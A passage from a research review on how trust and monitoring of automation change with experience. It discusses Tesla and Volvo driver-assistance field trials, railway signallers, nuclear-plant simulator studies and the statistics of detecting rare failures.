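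The division could also remove too much. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites Miller and Boyle's (2019) finding that people who had driven with lane-keeping assistance still took long glances away from the road after returning to manual control. If habits carry over like this, the automation causes some of the extra distraction in manual driving.

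Another difficulty is that drivers chose when to use the system. Across the three groups, the odds of using any automation were about 10% lower in the second half than in the first. Reagan and colleagues think some cautious drivers tried it and then gave it up. Suppose a cautious driver is distracted 5% of the time with Pilot Assist and a bold one 25%, and each uses it for an hour in the first half. The average is 15%. If the cautious driver then stops using it, the average rises to 25%, though neither driver has become more distracted while using it. Drivers also tend to switch the system on where the road is easy, and they might have been distracted there even without it.

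A group that drove the same car for four weeks without lane centring would have made it much easier to distinguish trust in the automation from comfort with the car, but none of the three groups did this.

### Drivers learn the reminders

In a second trial from IIHS and MIT, drivers adapted to the car's warnings as well as to its steering. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

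At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by detecting the slight force of the driver turning the wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon, a message and a flashing blue light. After up to 15 seconds without a response, it usually added a tone. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles |
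|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Between the first and last weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% (95% interval 15–38%) and that of escalated reminders fell by 64% (23–83%). Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders before it made a noise. In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent looking away from the road was 9 points higher. They still put a hand back on the wheel after about 2.8 seconds, but took it off again about a second sooner once the reminder had stopped.

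At 60 mph, these rates equal 16 to 20 reminders an hour, about as often as automation fails in many laboratory experiments. People learn quickly from events that happen every few minutes and have an immediate consequence. The drivers had almost no practice of this kind with serious failures. The rise in hands-off time in this trial may therefore reflect what drivers had learned about the reminders more than what they believed about Autopilot's steering.

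The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention. Before 52% of the first-stage reminders for which the video showed the hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Mueller and colleagues also coded behaviour only around the reminders, so they can't tell how attention changed over whole trips. Drivers also differed greatly. Four of the 14 were locked out a total of 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved one person.

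A field trial of a car that monitors the driver's gaze, as the Munich simulator did, might show a different pattern from the Tesla trial, even if drivers trusted both cars equally.

### Beyond the first month

Most field trials of partial automation are no longer than these. Gaspar and Carney (2019) studied ten drivers' attention on real roads but did not analyse how it changed over time. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, recruited 120 drivers for its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* but lent each a car for only four weeks.

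In one research programme lasting six to eight weeks, researchers trained 30 people, each on one of five Level 2 cars, and then filmed their daily commutes (AAA Foundation, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*; Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*). In related work that Reagan and colleagues summarise, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on the same stretches of motorway before and after six weeks of ordinary use. After six weeks, driving with automation took more mental effort than driving by hand, and the effort of driving with automation had fallen only on the less demanding stretch.

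That result doesn't fit the idea that people simply relax a little more each week. But the drivers may have supervised the car more carefully on a test drive along a set route than they did in their everyday driving. If supervising is still tiring after six weeks, that may also give people a reason to stop doing it.

Trust doesn't always keep rising on real roads either. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios report that in a 2025 on-road study by Metz and colleagues, people understood a prototype Level 3 car better and felt safer in it with repeated drives, but their overall trust did not increase.

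Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers who had owned their current car for between a month and ten years. Many described relying on their car's assistance more than they once had. One man said that his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a rear-view camera. The researchers concluded that over-reliance and complacency were common.

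These accounts cover longer periods than any of the trials, but each person gave only one interview and had to remember how they used to drive. Some had hardly used the systems in their cars. The clearest examples of lost skill involve parking aids, which drivers use every day and whose failures lead to a dented bumper. These examples provide little evidence about whether someone would notice a silent steering failure at motorway speed.

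In 2024, Mueller and colleagues wrote that their MIT partners were observing Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods. Such data would help show whether habits settle after the first month.

### Railway signallers after five years or more

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who each had at least five years' experience of a system called Automated Route Setting. The system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers watch it and can step in at any moment, for instance by setting a route before the system does, but they rarely switch it off.

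A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Afterwards, the signaller rated 19 statements about the system. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper, though nobody left his workstation for more than three minutes. Monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% of the time.

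The signallers' overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that the system worked well under normal conditions, and most thought it worked badly during disruption. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened a lot with those on similar workstations who intervened little. Those who intervened little trusted the system more and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. The study did not test what produced the signallers' trust.

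Reliability and competence usually have the strongest influence on trust in laboratory studies, where researchers give some people a good system and others a bad one, so differences in reliability can affect trust. The signallers studied by Balfe and colleagues all worked with the same system and agreed about its normal performance, so that shared belief can't explain why some of them intervene more than others. They did differ in how well they felt they understood the system. Balfe and colleagues suggest from the contrast with laboratory results that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different, but their data don't require such a large conclusion.

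The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, they could make 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, so there is probably a real pattern, but it is hard to say which statements belong to it. One statement about reliability separated the groups almost as clearly as those about understanding. It is also unclear whether understanding the system leads signallers to intervene less or the reverse, because a signaller who lets the system run sees more of its decisions and may come to understand it better as a result.

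Signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little gave similar trust ratings, which is the most relevant result for complacency. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the earlier point that a trust rating is a poor substitute for recording where people look. Signallers with more time off task did express more faith in the system, and Balfe and colleagues note that this could matter for complacency in automated driving.

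The signallers were evidently still watching after years of experience, but it's harder to say whether they watched enough. Nobody had worked out how often they should look, and when a signaller leaned back with his hands behind his head, the observer couldn't tell whether he was looking at the screens. The signallers also knew that someone was taking notes. The researchers did not observe them in their first year, so we don't know whether their monitoring had fallen since then. Signallers are trained professionals who see the system make poor decisions often enough to learn how it usually behaves, while the commuter gets less feedback about serious failures.

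### The failures are missing

Field researchers record drivers' hands, glances and ratings because these are available on every trip. When they study the moment automation ends, it is usually uneventful. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, for example, uses 290 cases in which the driver chose to take over in a non-critical situation.

The hours of use are too few to show much else. The three Volvo groups used Pilot Assist for 31.5 hours in the analysed footage, and the Tesla drivers used Autopilot for roughly 200 hours, if they averaged 60 mph. Assuming one serious failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one such failure is 3% in the Volvo footage and 18% in the Tesla trial.

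Distraction may well make people respond worse. Reagan and colleagues cite work by Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in which drivers using partial automation turned to other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one. According to IIHS, by 2020 investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that they had examined. But investigators study only crashes, so they don't see the distracted drivers who looked up in time.

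Measuring the response directly would take a far larger study. To record 80 failures at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, researchers would have to film 320 drivers like the commuter for a year.

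## Do laboratory calibration results apply to complacency built over months?

Laboratory experiments can often show whether a change makes people monitor better or worse. They are much less useful for predicting the size of the effect, and they provide very little evidence about how many failures a driver would miss after half a year without any.

### Direction, size and level

Suppose people in an experiment miss 20% of failures when the automation fails often and 40% when it fails rarely. A car maker could apply only the direction of this effect to the road and conclude that drivers, too, miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. It could also apply the size of the effect and assume that rarity doubles drivers' miss rate, or apply the level and assume that drivers miss 40% of rare failures.

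The direction of a laboratory effect needs the least evidence to be applied to the road. It should hold there if the same cause operates and nothing stronger counteracts it. The best evidence is a result that recurs with different tasks, people and failure rates. The prevalence effect has this kind of support, since it appears in students, licensed drivers and experts who read medical images.

Even so, the direction of a laboratory finding can reverse outside the laboratory. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people who use imperfect decision aids often underestimate how reliable the aids are. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to overestimate reliability. A car maker who relied only on the first finding might encourage drivers to trust a system they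 already trust too much.

To apply the size of a laboratory effect to the road, researchers need to know how it depends on everything that differs between the two. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency results from an interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, so researchers have many differences to account for. They also have to choose a scale for the effect, and the same laboratory result gives a different prediction on each. Suppose drivers miss 5% of common failures. If rarity adds 20 percentage points, as in the invented experiment, they will miss 25% of rare ones. They will miss 10% if rarity doubles the miss rate, and about 12% if it multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor as in the experiment.

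The miss rate depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In the air traffic control study with four display conditions, the share of people who missed a single failure differed by as much as 50 percentage points between conditions, even though everyone was tested in the same laboratory on much the same task. A miss rate is therefore a fair estimate for ordinary use only if researchers measured it under very similar conditions.

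### Why experience cannot calibrate trust to rare failures

People calibrate trust by comparing what they expect with what happens, and rare failures give them almost nothing to compare. Suppose serious failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of meeting none in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

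e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

For the commuter's 125 hours, this gives a limit of about one failure in 42 hours. At 250 hours of use a year, that rate would mean six serious failures annually. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 hours, she would need 3,000 hours without a failure, which would take 12 years. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 hours would take 120 years.

The error rate of a laboratory aid that errs in one trial out of five is far easier to learn. Such an aid makes about eight errors in 40 trials, which took Yang and colleagues' participants about nine minutes. That count is consistent with a true error rate between roughly 9% and 36%. At a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, the commuter would need 32 years to encounter eight failures.

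The limit of 3/n is an upper limit, and the actual failure rate may be far lower, so the commuter's high trust could be justified. But her trust would probably be just as high in a much worse car, because even at one failure per 200 hours, more than half of drivers would get through 125 hours without one. The calculation also holds only if she notices every failure. If some pass unnoticed because they do no harm, she can conclude even less from her clean record.

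Drivers could learn more from other people's records. If 10,000 owners each drove for 120 hours without a serious failure, their combined 1.2 million hours would rule out a failure rate above one per 400,000 hours for the roads and weather they drove in. Drivers' trust can therefore match the rate of rare failures only if someone collects such records and drivers believe them. Drivers would also have to remember the rate, and they tend to forget limits they have heard about but never experienced.

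Experiments in which trust tracks reliability show that people can learn from frequent errors, but are not evidence that people can learn how often a car fails when they have never seen it fail.

### Reasons to think that experiments understate complacency

The Munich studies suggested that frequent failures or takeover requests may keep participants more alert than ordinary users. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who worked by hand.

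The prevalence effect, in which people miss rare signals more often than common ones, also suggests that laboratory studies with inflated failure rates underestimate complacency. Participants have usually just heard about the system's limits and know that someone is watching them, which may make them more vigilant than they would be after months of routine use.

It is hard to say how much worse ordinary users would do. Molloy and Parasuraman's students met two failures an hour in the main sessions. A car that fails once in 1,000 hours fails 2,000 times less often, and no experiment covers that range. The effect might level off early, since a driver who has seen no failures in 1,000 hours may expect failure just as much as one who has seen none in ten. But habits can keep changing without any new information about failures. The Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel more often in the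 fourth week than in the first.

Frequent failures may also keep people's minds on the task less than detection rates suggest. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering was independent of the automation's reliability. If that holds more widely, failures may prompt people to look at a display without making them think about it. Some students in the spacecraft experiment opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still accepted its wrong diagnosis. However, comparing reliability levels within a laboratory session can't show whether minds wander more after six months without a failure.

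### Reasons to think that they overstate it

Laboratory participants are usually novices with a dull task and little to lose. Balfe and colleagues argue that results from such people might not apply to real operations because novices have a limited understanding of the work, some aspects of trust take time to develop, and payment or course credit only substitutes for real incentives. Experimenters tend to offer automation that is either on or off, whereas the railway signallers could correct a single doubtful decision and leave the system running.

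Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies attention, made a more basic criticism of vigilance research. Researchers have studied the vigilance decrement since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the late 1940s (see the historical review *The vigilance decrement*), and they often interpret it as a loss of capacity. In *In Search of Vigilance*, Hancock (2013) argued that it may be a sensible adjustment by people who did not choose the task but must give it constant attention because an outside authority demands it. He compared the resulting decline to an iatrogenic disease, an illness caused by medical treatment.

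If Hancock is right, the experimenter's demands cause some of the decline seen in experiments. A student who watches a dull display for course credit has good reason to save effort. The commuter could die if she misses a steering failure, so she might keep watching longer than the student would.

But the commuter also has to monitor because someone else requires it, and Hancock did not limit his criticism to laboratories. He argued that designers should create work that doesn't need enforced monitoring, and that they are more to blame than operators for poor detection. On this view, a driver whose attention drifts is reacting to a badly designed job, much as the student is. The criticism therefore gives more reason to avoid making people supervise reliable automation than to expect them to do it well. It also concerns decline within a single watch, whereas complacency over months may depend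 more on what people learn from one drive to the next.

Experienced operators may also relax without losing track of their work. Balfe and colleagues classed signallers as monitoring actively when they sat up and passively when they sat back. Signallers spent 21% of their time monitoring actively and 27% monitoring passively. They often intervened after a passive spell, so they were evidently still taking in information while they looked relaxed. But most of these interventions probably concerned decisions they had learned to expect from the system, and someone who stays alert to familiar problems can still miss a new one.

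### The dispute over professional operators

If novices were the main problem, experiments with professionals should give different results. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether they do, mostly over the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The effect is the claim that more extensive automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes people do worse when it fails, partly because they know less about what is going on. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 studies, few of which involved real operators in complex settings.

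Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Each crew used four versions of a computer system that helped them carry out operating procedures. The versions ranged from manual operation to a high degree of automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenario in more detail in a later reply to 15 commentaries. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. At each stage, the crew had to close another valve quickly to compensate for the stuck one.

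More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the fault, and it did not reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it will get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

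- The valve failed, but the computer system that supported the crew kept working. A better support system might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The test of awareness asked operators how important various plant measurements were, and not what their values had been. Someone may know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
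- With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real difference.
- The researchers did not measure performance when everything was working, so they could not test the predicted trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, replied that their sceptical conclusion still stood. They answered the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a statistical power of 0.94 and again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely, but power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller one.

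The measure of awareness remains a weak point. Operators rated the importance of each measurement on a six-point scale after the scenario ended, and the researchers reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement with experts. Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used test of situation awareness, objected that people may understand an event better afterwards than they did at the time. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the stuck valve was a recurring problem throughout the scenario, so experienced operators would have kept it in mind. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the operators knew the valve's state when they needed to.

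The experiment's most important limitation for studying complacency that builds over months is that its professional crews, like the students usually tested, faced frequent failures in a short experiment. Neither side's main arguments address this. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions and had a chance to observe it in the first part of each scenario. The support system may also have been new to them, since Skraaning and Jamieson mention unfamiliarity as a possible reason for the poor ratings. The experiment is therefore some evidence that trained crews can cope with a fault under high automation, but it can't show how they would respond if the same system had worked perfectly for six months.

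Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for complex workplaces, which seems the fairest reading. Accidents show that professionals sometimes lose track of automated systems, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Do scripted faults resemble real ones?

The objection about the valve led to a wider debate about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that many researchers define it too narrowly. They proposed three categories:

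- In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
- In a systemic failure, the problem arises in the wider system, as when a faulty sensor gives the automation false data and the automation acts on them as designed.
- In a breakdown of interaction, the automation behaves in a way that its users can't easily recognise, as when it switches to a mode they don't know about.

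A similar distinction matters in a car. If the commuter's steering motor loses power, the failure is elementary. If low sun blinds the camera and the car follows a crack in the road as if it were a lane marking, the failure is systemic. She would see both as failures of the automation, but her chances of noticing them in time might be very different. She could learn to treat low sun as a warning sign, while a loss of power may come without one.

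Most driving experiments use a narrow selection of failures. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies and classified 93 failure events. Of those, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation and 22 were takeover scenarios that an elementary failure could have caused; some events counted as both. Only two studies used systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may lack the resources for realistic scenarios, may choose what is convenient, or may not know how new systems will fail. Some research questions also don't need a variety of failures.

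The timing of scripted failures can be as unrealistic as their cause. Shayne Loft, whose group ran several of the air traffic control experiments described earlier, wrote in his commentary that participants usually get a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on the situation, and operators learn when they will probably need to step in. The signallers had learned something similar, since most thought their system coped badly with disruption. Experiments with random failures could therefore underestimate how well experienced people anticipate trouble.

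Real failures can also be harder to notice than scripted ones. Skraaning and Jamieson mention Air Transat Flight 236 as a case in which an active automatic system hid a component failure. A car's automatic steering could likewise hide a worn part by correcting a little more each day, until it could no longer compensate. An experiment that suddenly switches the steering off doesn't test whether people would notice such a gradual change.

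Realistic faults could thus make people look better or worse than they do in current experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson concede to Endsley that no evidence yet shows how responses differ between their categories of failure, and they have begun simulator studies of systemic failures in nuclear plants to find out. None of the 15 commentaries defended the usual selection of failures as representative, and Skraaning and Jamieson take this as a sign of agreement. The commentators may have had other concerns, although several called for more realistic scenarios.

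Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, notes that people generally understand a failure as performance below an accepted standard or expectation. More categories would not settle every disagreement, because someone still has to decide whose expectation counts and whether the system includes the organisation that trained the operator. Chiou sees the same difficulty with trust, for which Lee and See's definition is sound but researchers have created dozens of measures. A rating of five out of seven may therefore mean different things in different experiments, which is one more reason not to assume that levels of trust measured in the laboratory apply on the road.

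### Designs that come closer to ordinary use

Researchers can make an experiment resemble ordinary use in several ways, but each has a cost.

| Design | What becomes more realistic | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per person, with a large sample | No earlier failure has put people on guard | Long experience with the system |
| Telling people how reliable the system is | The failure rate can be as low as in real use | Habits that only experience creates |
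| A failure after many sessions | People have a routine | Large samples, because each person takes so long |
| Analysing only first failures | Earlier failures can't raise the average | Most of the data |
| Fitting a model to short sessions and testing it on long ones | Predictions can cover months | Confidence in any prediction that nobody has tested |

Large samples are feasible when each person attends only once. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes an air traffic control simulation with 204 students, 102 for each of two degrees of automation. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with one failure per person, groups of 102 give a good chance of telling a detection rate of 60% from one of 78%. That is enough to show the direction of many effects. But the students had only just started using the system, and they received course credit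 or 40 Australian dollars, plus a possible bonus of 5 to 20 dollars. Doubling the sample would make the results more precise, but the students' situation would still differ just as much from the commuter's.

An experimenter can tell participants that a system fails once in 10,000 hours, but they cannot experience that rate in a session. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a study in which participants looked for mines in sonar images with an automated aid, which gave many false alarms in one block and few in another. The researchers told some participants which way the aid tended to err. Nobody got feedback during these blocks, so the others could judge the aid only from the images. This separates the effect of information from that of learning by trial and error. Bowden and colleagues used instructions in a similar way to change how well people detected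 a single failure. But someone who has just read that a system rarely fails has not spent half a year getting used to it, and may treat the number as one more instruction to follow.

People have time to form habits if a failure comes after many sessions. The Munich drivers had used automated driving for about two hours when their car failed. Matching the commuter's experience would take 125 hours per person, so a study with two groups of 80 would need 20,000 hours of driving to record 160 failures. Researchers could avoid most of that driving by recruiting people who already own such a car and testing each of them once in a simulator. These drivers would already have their habits, but they would know they were in a simulator, and researchers could not randomly assign them to months of use or none.

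Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, looked at the first failure after automation had repeatedly worked correctly, comparing wrong advice with missing advice. Each person can have only one first failure, so a clean comparison of this kind needs different people for each type of error. Researchers could also analyse first failures in older experiments without collecting new data, but in many of those experiments the first failure did not follow a long run of successes.

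In principle, researchers can use a model to extrapolate from a short session to a long period of use, but several models may fit the short session equally well. The table compares two functions of the number of drives, n. One is the power function from the earlier example, 4 × n^0.1, and the other is 5 − e^(−(n−1)/3), which levels off at 5.

| Number of drives | Trust if it keeps rising | Trust if it levels off |
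|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.70 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 5.04 | 4.95 |
| 125 | 6.48 | 5.00 |

Over the first ten drives, the curves always differ by less than 0.1 points, far too little to detect with a questionnaire. After 125 drives, they are almost 1.5 points apart. A better fit to the first ten drives would not help much in choosing between the curves, but a single questionnaire after six months probably would.

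Predicting behavior at six months from ten drives extrapolates much further than Tan and colleagues did, so a convincing test would require researchers to publish their prediction first and then measure the same people again. Trust would be fairly easy to test this way, because drivers could use their own cars and fill in a questionnaire at the end. Testing detection would be much harder, because researchers would have to arrange a failure after six months, safely and without warning, and each driver could meet a first failure only once.
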